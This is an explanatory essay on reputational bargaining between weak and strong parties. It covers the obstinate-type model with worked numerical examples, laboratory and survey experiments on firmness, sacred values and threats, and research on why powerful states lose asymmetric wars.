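A party that is free to concede can still benefit if its opponent thinks it may be committed to its demand. Abreu and Gul (2000) built the standard model of this in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each side has some probability of being an obstinate type, which never lowers its demand. Otherwise, it is free to concede but can imitate an obstinate type for as long as it likes. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses a simple form of the model in which the two sides are equally patient and make equal demands.

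In a hypothetical example, a village and a mining company are dividing a gain worth 1. Each demands a share α of 0.6, so the side that holds out gets 0.6 and the side that concedes gets 1 − α, or 0.4. Each side's reputation for firmness is the probability, in the other side's view, that it is obstinate. The village's reputation is 0.2 and the company's is 0.05.

A company that is free to concede has to keep deciding whether to wait a little longer. Waiting costs it interest on the 0.4 it could have now, or 0.4r per month if its discount rate is r. In return, the village might give in, which would be worth an extra 0.2 to the company. If the village were sure to concede soon, the company would always wait, and if the village were very unlikely to, the company would give in immediately. The company is willing to do either only if the village concedes at a rate λ for which 0.2λ = 0.4r. By the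 same reasoning the company concedes at that rate too. In general,

λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1)

At a discount rate of 5% a month, each side concedes at a rate of 10% a month.

Each month of holding out makes a side look more obstinate, and its reputation grows at the same 10% rate. Starting from 0.2, the village's reputation would reach certainty in about 16 months, while the company's, starting from 0.05, would take 30. But both must reach certainty at the same time. Once the company was sure that the village would never concede, it would give in immediately. A flexible village would expect this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of concession.

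The company therefore has to catch up at the start, and it can do so only by sometimes conceding at once. The probability is one minus its own reputation divided by the village's:

1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75

If the company doesn't concede immediately, the village raises its estimate of the probability that the company is obstinate from 0.05 to 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, the same probability that the company assigns to the village being obstinate.

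A flexible village expects 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. A flexible company expects 0.4, since it can do no better than concede immediately. Together this makes 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the cost of delay. When the company concedes at once, nothing is lost. In the remaining quarter of cases each side expects only 0.4, so 0.2 is lost on average, and a quarter of 0.2 is 0.05. (If both sides happen to be obstinate, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, they never agree. That loss doesn't appear in these payoffs, which belong to sides that are free to concede.)

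The village gains because its stronger reputation shortens the dispute. If its reputation were only 0.05, like the company's, neither side would concede immediately and each would expect a payoff of 0.4. Raising the village's reputation to 0.2 increases its expected payoff to 0.55 and leaves the company's at 0.4.

The company's size has no direct effect, but it matters if it makes the company more patient, as Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in their survey, *Reputational Bargaining*. When the sides differ in patience, each concedes at whatever rate keeps the other willing to wait, so the company has to concede faster to an impatient village. Its reputation then grows faster whenever it holds out. Their more general formulas change the example as follows.

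| Situation | Who may concede at once | Village expects | Company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reputations 0.05 | Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Village 0.2, company 0.05 | Company, probability 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Same, but village twice as impatient | Village, probability 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Same impatient village, demanding only 0.55 | Company, probability 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A village under financial pressure can thus lose the whole benefit of a reputation four times as good as the company's. It can recover a little of that benefit by asking for less. The company gains less from waiting when the demand is smaller, so the village has to be more likely to concede at any given moment to keep the company waiting. A village that still hasn't conceded therefore earns its reputation sooner.

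Patience matters even more when obstinate types are very rare, because the contest then lasts so long that the side whose reputation grows faster overcomes any fixed head start. If obstinate types also come in many varieties, each side's share approaches the bargaining weight given by the patience formula. With a rate of 7% against the manufacturer's 3%, the supplier's share therefore returns to about 0.3, as if nobody could be obstinate. So a reputation for firmness helps a weak and impatient party only if obstinacy is a serious possibility. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser think it often is, and cite data from eBay's Best Offer platform, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement.

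The results also depend on how the obstinacy arises. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Shinsuke Kambe in which neither side starts out obstinate, but each may become stuck with its demand after making it. Both sides then choose demands that add up to exactly what is available and would produce a tie in the race to certainty. If the village has a 0.2 chance of getting stuck, the company has a 0.05 chance, and they are equally patient, they agree immediately, with about 0.65 going to the village and 0.35 to the company.

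Sanktjohanser (2025) lets stubborn parties choose their own opening demands. When stubbornness is unlikely, almost any division can then be an equilibrium, so the precise figures are hard to treat as forecasts. The basic tendency to imitate stubborn parties seems better supported, since *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) found it in laboratory subjects.

### When the stronger side can go elsewhere

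The company in the example had no alternative to a deal with the village. If it could get 0.5 by mining somewhere else, it would leave rather than accept 0.4, and a village that imitated an obstinate one would drive it away. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that obstinacy can lose its effect when such an alternative exists. If each side would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, each reveals as soon as possible that it is willing to compromise. A similar result holds if only one side can leave, or if the chance to leave comes later. Two flexible and equally patient sides then split the gain about evenly, while a village that really is obstinate loses the deal.

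An alternative can have this effect even if it would make no difference in ordinary bargaining. Under the outside option principle, an alternative worth 0.45 doesn't help a company that would get 0.5 anyway. The same alternative makes a large difference against a village that may be obstinate, because 0.45 is better than the 0.4 on offer. An alternative worth 0.35 doesn't help the company in either case.

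A village that knew the company could get 0.45 elsewhere could demand 0.54 instead of 0.6, which would again make conceding better for the company than leaving. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) allows for many such positions in a model of a buyer and a seller, and still predicts no delay when commitment is rare, because the buyer immediately accepts the seller's price or leaves. *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (2022) reports that alternatives reduced the imitation of obstinate types in the laboratory, too.

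Strong parties usually have better alternatives than weak ones, which severely limits what a reputation for firmness can achieve. The limit matters less when the strong side wants something only the weak side can provide, as when a government wants its neighbour to change a law.

### One reputation in several disputes

A large company may have to bargain with more than one village. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a central party bargaining with two opponents at once, each of which sees any concession made to the other. The central party is either obstinate in both disputes or flexible in both. Conceding to one opponent reveals that it is flexible, so the other opponent has no reason to give in and the central party concedes there too.

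They find that linking the disputes changes payoffs if and only if one of the opponents has a strictly higher initial reputation than both other parties. If the central party is at least as reputable as both opponents, or the two opponents tie for first place, everyone gets the same as in two separate disputes. If one opponent is strictly ahead, there are two possibilities:

- If the central party's reputation is no higher than the other opponent's, the leading opponent loses, the other opponent gains, and the central party's total stays the same.
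- If the central party's reputation lies between those of the two opponents, both it and the leading opponent lose, and the least reputable opponent does at least as well as before.

The central party therefore never gains. For example, a company with a reputation of 0.05 might face an upper village with a reputation of 0.2 and a lower village with a reputation of 0.02. The disputes are equally large, and all parties have the same patience and demands as before. The formulas from *Reputational Spillovers* give these payoffs.

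| Party | Reputation | Separate disputes | Linked disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper village | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Company, both disputes together | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Lower village | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

In a separate dispute, the lower village would concede to the company immediately with probability 0.6, because its reputation is weaker than the company's. Linking the disputes removes the company's advantage. The upper village has the strongest reputation, so it waits at first while the company and the lower village contest their dispute. Holding out now delays two settlements, so the company loses interest on 0.8 instead of 0.4. The company will keep holding out only if the lower village concedes twice as fast as it would in a separate dispute.

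The faster rate also makes the lower village's reputation grow twice as fast while it doesn't concede. It would catch up with the upper village in about 11.5 months, while the company would need almost 14. To close this gap, the company has to concede to both villages at the start with probability 0.21. If the dispute with the upper village were three times as large, that probability would rise to about 0.56 and the lower village's expected payoff would be 0.51.

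Schelling argued that a party with many negotiations has an advantage because it can say that a concession in one would hurt it in the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser accept that premise but find that the linkage never helps the party. The results differ partly because Schelling's union deliberately pledges its reputation and convinces the employer that it has done so, whereas the company in the newer model has only a reputation that its opponents keep revising.

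The company can still lose if it bargains with the villages one after the other, even when all three start with equal reputations. If the second village learns that the first dispute has ended but not who gave way, it becomes less likely to think the company is obstinate, since an obstinate company would never have settled by conceding. A company in this position may do better to persuade the second village that the first case was different, but the model rules this out by assuming that a party flexible in one dispute is flexible in all of them.

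### Precedents and ultimatums

In Pei's full model, the same two sides bargain over many rounds, and the terms of each deal become the fallback for the next. A side that stays flexible in one round risks more than one bad round, because its opponent can claim everything and set a precedent. Committing to a half share protects against this. If the opponent still claims everything, their claims conflict and both lose that round's gain, but the old precedent still holds.

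Pei proves that, when both sides are very patient and lose very little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every round. An unequal starting division need not last, although a side whose share has fallen almost to nothing can expect to keep getting almost nothing. Pei proves only that such equilibria exist, and assumes that the two sides are equally patient and lose equally by committing, so the result doesn't show that a poor party could defend a fair precedent against a rich one. It does suggest that a party might fight hard over something small because it is concerned about the next deal, and an observer could easily mistake that concern for strong feelings about the current one.

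Threatening to take a dispute to a court or arbitrator can strengthen or weaken a party's reputation. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) replaces the obstinate type with a justified one, which never concedes and goes to court as soon as its evidence is ready. A party with no evidence can bluff by threatening to sue. Each month without a lawsuit makes a party look less justified if justified parties sue more often than bluffers, and more justified if bluffers sue more often.

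When evidence can be ready quickly, the damage from not suing is the larger effect, and the side that could have sued settles immediately on its opponent's terms. Ekmekci and Zhang show that when justified parties are rare and many different demands are possible, the rate at which a party gets chances to sue replaces its discount rate in the patience formula if it is the higher of the two. Two sides with discount rates of 5% a month would normally split evenly. If one side had chances to sue arriving at a rate of 10% a month, its share would fall to 5/(5 + 10), or a third. When both sides have frequent chances, the dispute may continue indefinitely without either side's reputation improving. A weak party that keeps threatening to strike, sue or walk out can therefore do worse than one that never had the option.

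### How far an obstinate type resembles a party that cares

Abreu and Gul call their obstinate types irrational and say that their model concerns uncertainty about an opponent's posture rather than about how much the opponent values the deal. A villager who cares deeply about getting 0.6 would still normally take 0.59 over nothing, whereas an obstinate type demanding 0.6 would refuse it.

Caring more about the whole gain doesn't change the result here either. If the village values every share twice as much, it loses twice as much interest by waiting but also gains twice as much if the company concedes, so the company's chance of conceding immediately stays at 0.75.

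Strong feelings can still help indirectly. They might persuade the company that the village is more likely to be obstinate, or make the village more patient. But feelings that come from need usually make it less patient, and the impatient village lost its advantage even though its reputation was just as good.

The closest match is a party for which conceding would be worse than no deal. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) models a seller whose production costs the buyer cannot observe. If the object is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller either 0.2 or 0.7 to make, a low-cost seller would gain 0.3 by accepting an offer of 0.5, while a high-cost seller would lose 0.2. The high-cost seller can credibly refuse forever without being irrational or bound by anything. It doesn't need to moderate its demand to build a reputation for firmness, and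 in equilibrium it demands the entire surplus.

The buyer can avoid this fight by offering a price high enough for both kinds of seller to accept immediately. Pei and Vairo find that the buyer risks a lower offer only when the gap in costs is large and the low-cost seller is likely enough. Otherwise, a low-cost seller gets the same price as a high-cost one. Soft targets in Sechser's model benefit similarly when the strong state thinks they are probably tough.

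The supplier whose owners valued refusing a bad offer at 30 resembles the high-cost seller. It would reject 20 forever, but would accept 31 if it had no hope of getting more. A stronger party whose offer is refused can test which type it faces by raising the offer slightly. If the weaker side's limit is just above the first offer, the increase may settle the dispute, while an obstinate type would refuse anything short of its full demand. The test isn't conclusive, because a flexible party imitating an obstinate one would also refuse for a while.

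## Laboratory and survey experiments

Economists can put an obstinate type into a real negotiation by programming a computer to demand a fixed share and never lower it, then see whether people imitate it and what happens when they do. Psychologists and political scientists have run related experiments on issues that people call sacred, on unequal alternatives and on military threats. Much of this work shows that firmness delays agreement, makes it harder to reach or makes it less rewarding. There is far less evidence that the firm side gets more.

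### Winning more and agreeing less often

A firm negotiator can get better terms in the deals it makes and still do worse on average, because it makes fewer deals. The supplier's alternative to a deal is worth 10, and the manufacturer's is worth 40. Suppose either could hold out for 60 instead of settling for 50, and that holding out raises the chance of ending without a deal from 10% to 30%. The supplier's average result would fall from 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, while the manufacturer's would rise from 49 to 54.

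The supplier gains from holding out only if the talks fail less than 28% of the time, while the manufacturer can tolerate a failure rate of up to 55%. The same toughness therefore benefits the manufacturer, the stronger side, more. A researcher who looked only at completed deals would conclude that each side gained ten points.

### Imitating someone who never gives in

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer turned Abreu and Gul's model into a laboratory game. Two people each claim a share of a sum. If their claims add up to more than the sum, each repeatedly chooses between insisting and giving in. When the experimenters added computer players with fixed demands, subjects imitated those demands, as the model predicts. But Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser point out that subjects also demanded more and fought for longer than it predicts. A natural explanation is that some of the human subjects were obstinate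 too, so there were more obstinate players than the experimenters had added. Other subjects opened by claiming only a third of the sum, which Embrey and colleagues attribute to a wish to avoid conflict.

The longer fights hurt the imitators. In the model, two sides with equal reputations already expect no more than they would get by conceding on the first day, and fighting longer can only reduce what they expect.

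Tom-Reiel Heggedal, Leif Helland and Magnus Våge Knutsen used a more complex game in *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*. They recruited 392 students in Norway and Denmark, who took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after every round. In some sessions, one opponent in four was a robot that demanded 70% and never lowered its demand. In some sessions, either player could also walk out, which gave each of them a third of the sum.

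Selfish players who know that nobody is obstinate should settle immediately, with about 53% going to whoever proposes first and 47% to the other player. By the outside option principle, the chance to leave with 33% shouldn't affect this split, because 33% is less than either player's share. But 33% is more than the 30% that a robot leaves its opponent, so a human should gain nothing by imitating a robot, as in Compte and Jehiel's model.

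The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When nobody could leave, 45% of the opening demands that people made were for exactly 70%. When they could leave, the figure was 13%, and the average delay fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. (These figures leave out the first three games, to give the players time to learn.)

Imitation didn't benefit the players as a group. They all had the same alternatives and the same chance of going first, so whatever one person won by bluffing, the other lost, and the delay hurt both. When there were robots to imitate and no exit, pairs of people wasted about six percentage points more of the sum than when there were no robots. Some individuals may still have gained from imitation.

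People also needed something to imitate. In the sessions without robots, only about one opening demand in ten was for more than two-thirds, whether or not the players could leave. The players who made these demands kept making them in later games, although the demands rarely succeeded, and Heggedal and colleagues regard these players as the truly obstinate people in the sample. Hardly anyone seems to have copied them, but that comparison rests on only 80 people, so a modest amount of copying could have gone undetected.

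The experimenters suspect that, without robots, players had no common idea of what an obstinate person would insist on. Allowing only demands of 50% or 70% raised the share of 70% demands in games without robots by 15 percentage points, but the increase was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. They also revealed after each game whether the opponent had been a human or a robot, in case people bluffed only when they could be mistaken for robots. This changed the share of 70% demands by less than one percentage point.

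If they are right, a reputation for firmness depends on others recognising what kind of firmness it is. Schelling's union has this advantage because employers have met cost-of-living rules before and can work out what figure the union is bound to. A village making an unfamiliar demand would probably have more trouble convincing the mining company that it would never accept less.

The option to walk out did not save money by preventing delay, as it should have, because people used it too often. In the sessions with robots, about 18% of the matches between two humans ended with the second player leaving immediately, and every early exit destroyed a third of the sum. Many of those who left had turned down more than a third of the sum. In the sessions without robots, the average demand that led someone to leave was 61%. Leaving instead of accepting such a demand costs the person who leaves about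 6% of the sum and the opponent about 28%.

Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair splits. These players are the closest the experiment comes to a party with issue commitment. Like the supplier whose owners valued refusing a bad offer, they gave up money in that match to refuse one. Their refusals might have helped the next person by teaching opponents to ask for less, but the data can't show this. Accepted opening demands averaged 53%, the same figure the theory predicts for players who care only about money.

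### Issues that people call sacred

The students in Oslo and Copenhagen were arguing about small sums, but Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The reality and myth of sacred issues in ideologically-based negotiations*, studied commitments that people describe as beyond any price. Their examples include "Jerusalem is not up for discussion" and the claim that no one can put a dollar value on human life. They wanted to know whether the effect of such an issue depends on what alternatives the negotiators have if they don't reach a deal.

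Sacred issues damaged negotiations, but when negotiators thought their alternatives were weak, these issues had no effect on the results or on what they thought of their opponents. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that acting on one's principles may depend on having strong enough alternatives. They suggest calling some of these issues "pseudo-sacred", which the Program on Negotiation explains as off-limits under some conditions but not all.

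This result does not suggest that the side with the sacred issue won more, and it counts against the hope that principle can make up for a weak bargaining position. In the split-the-surplus example, the owners' principles added a fixed 20 points to the supplier's value of no deal. If those points shrink as the supplier gets closer to bankruptcy, the principles help least when the supplier is weakest. A manufacturer that understood this would try to take away the supplier's other customers rather than change the owners' principles.

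On a more generous interpretation, negotiators with poor alternatives may have kept their principles and worked harder to find a deal that respected them. The absence of any effect on the results is also compatible with this.

People in a real conflict may be much less accommodating. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments with Palestinians and Israelis on compromises over issues the participants considered sacred. Offering material incentives for compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

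*Reframing Sacred Values* draws on experiments with random samples of three publics involved in the same conflict, and contrasts these samples with the American college students who volunteer for most studies of this kind. It also uses interviews with leaders to compare their answers with those of their constituents.

These reactions violate an assumption behind most of the bargaining models. In the two-issue model, the large state could get more of A by giving up more of B. But if A is sacred and B is money, a bigger payment may make a deal less likely. For the same reason, raising an offer slightly is an unreliable test of whether a party is obstinate or merely has a high limit. Someone insulted by the extra money would look obstinate, even though a symbolic concession might have persuaded them.

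This has one advantage for a weak party, because the stronger side's most plentiful resource is often money, and offering it here is useless or counterproductive. The stronger side then has to offer something it also finds hard to give, such as a concession on one of its own values, and it may well refuse. Ginges and colleagues measured opposition to compromise, so their results show that agreement became harder to reach, but not that either side would have got better terms by caring more.

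These participants' answers are hard to reconcile with the behavior of negotiators who gave up their sacred issues when their alternatives were poor. One possibility is that people find it easier to hold to a principle when answering a question about a possible deal than when talks are about to fail. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that Palestinians and Israelis cared about these issues more deeply than most people care about anything in a laboratory.

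### Who knows that the weaker side is weak

A party's alternative to a deal can affect the terms only if at least one negotiator takes it into account. In *Knowledge of Opponents’ Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations*, Wong (2015) paired 224 students from two London universities as employers and employees. Each pair had up to 30 minutes to settle six issues in a job contract, including salary, bonus and annual leave. Without a deal, the employer would get 6,000 points and the employee 1,200. Splitting every issue evenly would give each of them 6,400, while trading concessions across issues could raise the joint total from 12,800 to 18,800.

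Both sides knew their own alternative, and Wong varied whether each also knew the other's. Before receiving this information, people assumed their opponents' alternatives were similar to their own. On average, employers guessed that the employee's alternative was worth 5,690 points, and employees guessed that the employer's was worth 1,375.

| Who knew the other side's alternative | Employee's share | Employer's share | Joint points |
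|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.5% | 47.5% | 16,929 |
| Only the employer | 46.1% | 53.9% | 16,086 |
| Only the employee | 48.4% | 51.6% | 17,964 |
| Both | 45.2% | 54.8% | 15,789 |

When neither side knew the other's alternative, the employees did slightly better than the employers, even though their own alternative was far worse. Their share fell when either side found out. A weak party that holds firm may therefore only be misinformed. An employee who believes that the employer has just 1,375 points to fall back on will bargain as an equal, and an observer could easily attribute this to how much the employee cares about the job's terms.

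An employer who knew that the employee was weak took a larger share of a smaller total. Wong suspects that such employers concentrated on claiming what they felt entitled to and stopped looking for trades. When only the employee knew of this weakness, employees seem to have looked harder for trades, perhaps to keep the employer from leaving. Multiplying the average shares by the average totals suggests that employers earned most in this case. An employer in Wong's game would therefore have done better by revealing its own alternative than by learning the employee's.

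Zartman and Rubin claim that unequal parties negotiate efficiently because each side knows its role. Wong's results also cast doubt on that explanation, since pairs produced the smallest joint total when both sides knew exactly how unequal they were. Unequal parties may still negotiate efficiently for some other reason. Wong's experiment had no equal pairs for comparison, and the earlier experiments Wong reviews disagree about whether unequal pairs do better than equal ones.

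It is less clear whether the experiment supports the outside option principle, because Wong describes the percentages sometimes as shares of the surplus and sometimes as shares of the whole "resource pie". If they are shares of the whole, the near-even split in uninformed pairs fits the principle, since the employer's 6,000 points were less than it would have got anyway. If they are shares of the surplus, the same result fits the formula that the principle was meant to correct. Either way, learning about the alternatives moved the split by several percentage points, although the alternatives stayed the same.

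Wong always gave the employer the better alternative, so some of the difference between the two sides may come from their roles. Roles can't explain why the shares changed with what people knew. Only four of the 224 students said they had revealed their own alternative during the talks. It was sensible for the employees to keep theirs private, but on these figures many of the employers would have done better to reveal theirs.

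### Why a stronger side's promise to stop is hard to believe

Better information about a strong opponent can also make a weak party resist more. Suppose a small state holds land worth 100 and a powerful neighbour demands half of it. If the small state refuses, it keeps 30 on average after a fight. If it complies, it keeps 50 if the neighbour is satisfied and nothing if the neighbour comes back for the rest. Complying is better only if the chance that the neighbour stops is more than 30/50, or 60%.

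If the neighbour grows stronger, so that fighting is worth only 20 to the small state, complying becomes more attractive because the small state needs only a 40% chance that the neighbour will stop at half. But a stronger neighbour has less reason to stop there. If the small state's estimate of that chance falls from 65% to 35%, it will refuse a demand that it would have accepted from a weaker neighbour.

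In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested this reasoning on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The respondents played policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and threatened "active measures" if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had later pressed Vietnam for more.

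Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 on a five-point scale and lowered belief in its promise of restraint by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.3 and barely changed belief in the threat. So a strong state can apparently make its promises more believable without making its threats less believable. Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist.

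On balance, power still helped China. Respondents were less willing to resist when China was the stronger side, because their added fear of its threat outweighed their added distrust of its promise. Cebul and colleagues offer that distrust as a reason why threats by very strong states so often fail. They argue that more power could increase resistance when everyone already believes the threat, since it would then add little fear but much distrust. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still add fear. The effects were also small, with China's power and its record each explaining less than 2% of the variation in willingness to resist.

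The experiment is especially useful for separating resolve from issue commitment. The islands were the same in every version of the story, but people's willingness to fight for them changed with what they believed China would do next. An observer of a real crisis could easily conclude that a government is defiant because it cares greatly about the issue, when it is defiant because it expects a further demand whatever it does. Sechser's targets fight to look tough next time, but a target that distrusts the other side's promises has a reason to fight even if doing so won't improve its reputation.

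### Small stakes, strangers and short sessions

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection effect because a weak party that gives in immediately stays in the data. Random assignment also means that the people who learned about their opponent's alternative were, on average, no cleverer or better prepared than those who didn't. So when the employees in Wong's experiment did worse after the employers learned how weak the employees' alternatives were, the information was very probably the cause.

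The stakes were tiny. Wong paid ten pence for every 100 points, so the difference between an employee's best and worst average results came to less than £2. Walking out on principle over such a sum costs very little, and the students in Heggedal and colleagues' experiment may have done so more readily than they would have over a year's wages. But people might also defend a large sum more stubbornly than a small one, so it isn't clear in which direction the small stakes bias the results.

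In games like Wong's, a payoff table sets how much each issue is worth to each participant. This lets the experimenter control their preferences exactly, but someone who can earn 4,000 points on annual leave doesn't care about it in the way that a village cares about its water. The table can make an issue valuable to a participant, but it doesn't create the anger, loyalty or shame that might make a person keep going even when they stand to lose more than they gain. Ginges and colleagues studied people who already had those feelings, but had no actual negotiation to observe.

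Heggedal and colleagues matched players at random for each game. This keeps the statistics clean but removes most of what makes reputations valuable outside the laboratory. Players could not build a reputation for firmness with one opponent and use it against another, as the company in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model has to, or fight over a small matter to protect a precedent.

Time is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. In their game the sum shrank at the same rate for both players, so it can't test whether impatience would deprive real people of the benefit of a reputation, as it did the village. An hour-long session also can't reproduce resolve that lasts through years of hardship.

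Surveys about war also have the problem that ordinary citizens don't negotiate for their countries. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to react in the same direction as the public, and perhaps to pay more attention to promises, because leaders are more used to thinking several moves ahead. The results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, though none of those respondents would have had to face the consequences of a war.

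A more direct test of issue commitment would recruit people who really support a cause and have them bargain over a donation to it against an opponent with a much better alternative. A comparison group with the same poor alternative would bargain over a donation to a cause they don't care about. If the supporters got more money for their cause than the comparison group did, even after counting failed negotiations, their commitment would have helped them.

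## Wars and military threats between unequal states

Wars test resolve through years of casualties, taxes and conscription. Researchers can roughly measure each side's aggregate power by counting its people and soldiers. Judging how much each side cared is much harder from the historical record, and many of the disagreements about why weak states win stem from this difficulty.

### From unequal power to unequal stakes

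France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men. After 1946 it fought the Vietminh, a Vietnamese nationalist movement, with an army that grew to nearly 200,000, but by 1954 it had conceded defeat. The United States later sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam, and it also withdrew. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) tried to explain these defeats and those of other strong powers in Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus and elsewhere.

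His argument begins with the fact that only one side can invade the other. The Vietminh could not land an army in France, so the French were never fighting for their country's survival, while the Vietnamese were fighting against occupation. Unequal power therefore makes the war total for the weaker side and limited for the stronger one. Even at the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25 percent of the American population.

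Low stakes make the stronger side politically vulnerable. In a total war nobody disputes that military spending comes first, but in a limited war it has to compete with other public spending. Taxes rise, the government may need a draft, and families ask what the sacrifice is for. Mack thinks that moral objections also grow when less is at stake. British people did not protest when their air force burned Dresden, whereas the bombing of Vietnamese villages caused an outcry in the United States, and he doubts that the reason was greater British callousness.

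The last step is withdrawal, which can happen without a military defeat. French forces crushed the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, but France still gave up Algeria within four years. During the Tet offensive of 1968, the Vietnamese revolutionaries lost heavily by the usual military measures. But President Johnson then decided not to run again, and the US government for the first time refused its commanders' request for more men.

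To win, Mack's insurgents must avoid being crushed and keep inflicting losses on the stronger side. The second task is easier against an occupying army, which must either spread out and expose small units or concentrate and leave most of the country unguarded. Sending more troops can avoid that choice, but it increases the burden at home.

In this account, the weaker side's commitment to the issue keeps it fighting until the stronger side, which lacks that commitment, eventually ends the war. As in Fearon's bargaining range, much of what the weaker side gains comes from the stronger side's reluctance to accept the losses needed to win.

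The best evidence for the link between stakes and persistence may be the behaviour of European settlers. Settlers in Algeria, unlike voters in Paris, could lose everything if the rebels won. When France prepared to leave, the settlers tried to fight on alone. Mack expected settler governments, such as Rhodesia's, to be in many ways more formidable opponents than the far richer countries the settlers came from, because a government fighting for survival faces almost no domestic pressure to hold back.

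Other cases fit Mack's argument less well. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, although neither country could have invaded it. Mack answers that Moscow saw both countries as vital to its security and feared that their ideas would spread. Portugal, the weakest of the colonial powers, held on to its African territories after France and Britain had let theirs go. Mack suggests that Portuguese businesses were too weak to keep the economic benefits of empire once Portugal gave up political control, so it had more to lose by leaving. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that a strong state can care a great deal about a war that doesn't threaten its survival. An analyst therefore has to find out what each side thought was at stake instead of inferring it from their relative power.

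### How often the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined about two centuries of wars in the Correlates of War data set, a standard catalogue of armed conflicts. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, since strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times as much power. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these asymmetric wars.

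A country can reach the five-to-one ratio with only about 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers, because the measure multiplies the two and then halves the stronger side's total. Many of the wars were far more unequal than that. The United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population and armed forces, a ratio of about 50 to 1 on this measure. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. That is reasonable for a theory in which insurgents win by avoiding defeat, but it raises the weak side's success rate.

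Weak sides have won more often over time. The appendix to *How the Weak Win Wars* lists 110 asymmetric wars that began before 1900, and the weak side won 19 of them, or 17%. Since weak sides won nearly 30% of the wars overall, they must have won more than 40% of those that began later.

Arreguín-Toft uses this trend as one of three objections to Mack. If the gap in power determines the gap in stakes, weak sides should win about equally often in every period as long as the gap in power stays the same, but they didn't. He also objects that unequal stakes can't explain why some of these wars end in months and others last for years, even though political vulnerability takes time to develop.

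Finally, he objects that relative power is a poor guide to how much a state cares. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it believed that its empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route past the Cape, and that the route depended on controlling the land behind the Cape. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility. A strong state's resolve may also increase sharply once it starts fighting.

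Mack partly answers the objections about time. He argues that colonial armies won quickly in the nineteenth century because local forces met them in open battle with inferior weapons. These wars ended before opposition could form at home. Later insurgents avoided open battle, and their wars lasted long enough for unequal stakes to matter. Arreguín-Toft replies that weak sides don't always fight as guerrillas and that some guerrillas lose quickly, so the theory still needs an account of strategy.

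The objection about power and resolve is harder to answer. It breaks the link between a state's power and its stakes, but most of the case for issue commitment survives, because a weak state that cares more than its opponent, whatever the reason, could still have an advantage.

### Matching strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. Each side can use a direct strategy, meant to destroy or stop the opponent's armed forces, or an indirect strategy, meant to destroy the opponent's will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including attacks on civilians.

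| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Conventional defence | Strong side, quickly |
| Conventional attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak side, after a long war |
| Barbarism, such as bombing civilians | Conventional defence | Weak side, after a long war |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong side |

When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage. Guerrillas reduce that advantage by refusing battle, but they depend on places to hide and on civilians who will feed and inform them. A ruthless enough enemy can destroy both. Russia failed for decades to subdue the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, then cut down so much of Chechnya's forest that it could bring up heavy artillery. Britain defeated the Boer guerrillas with the help of concentration camps, in which as many as 28,000 women and children died.

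The data broadly support him. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weak sides won 63% of the wars in which the approaches differed. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69. Weak sides without outside help were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed, so foreign support probably doesn't account for the pattern.

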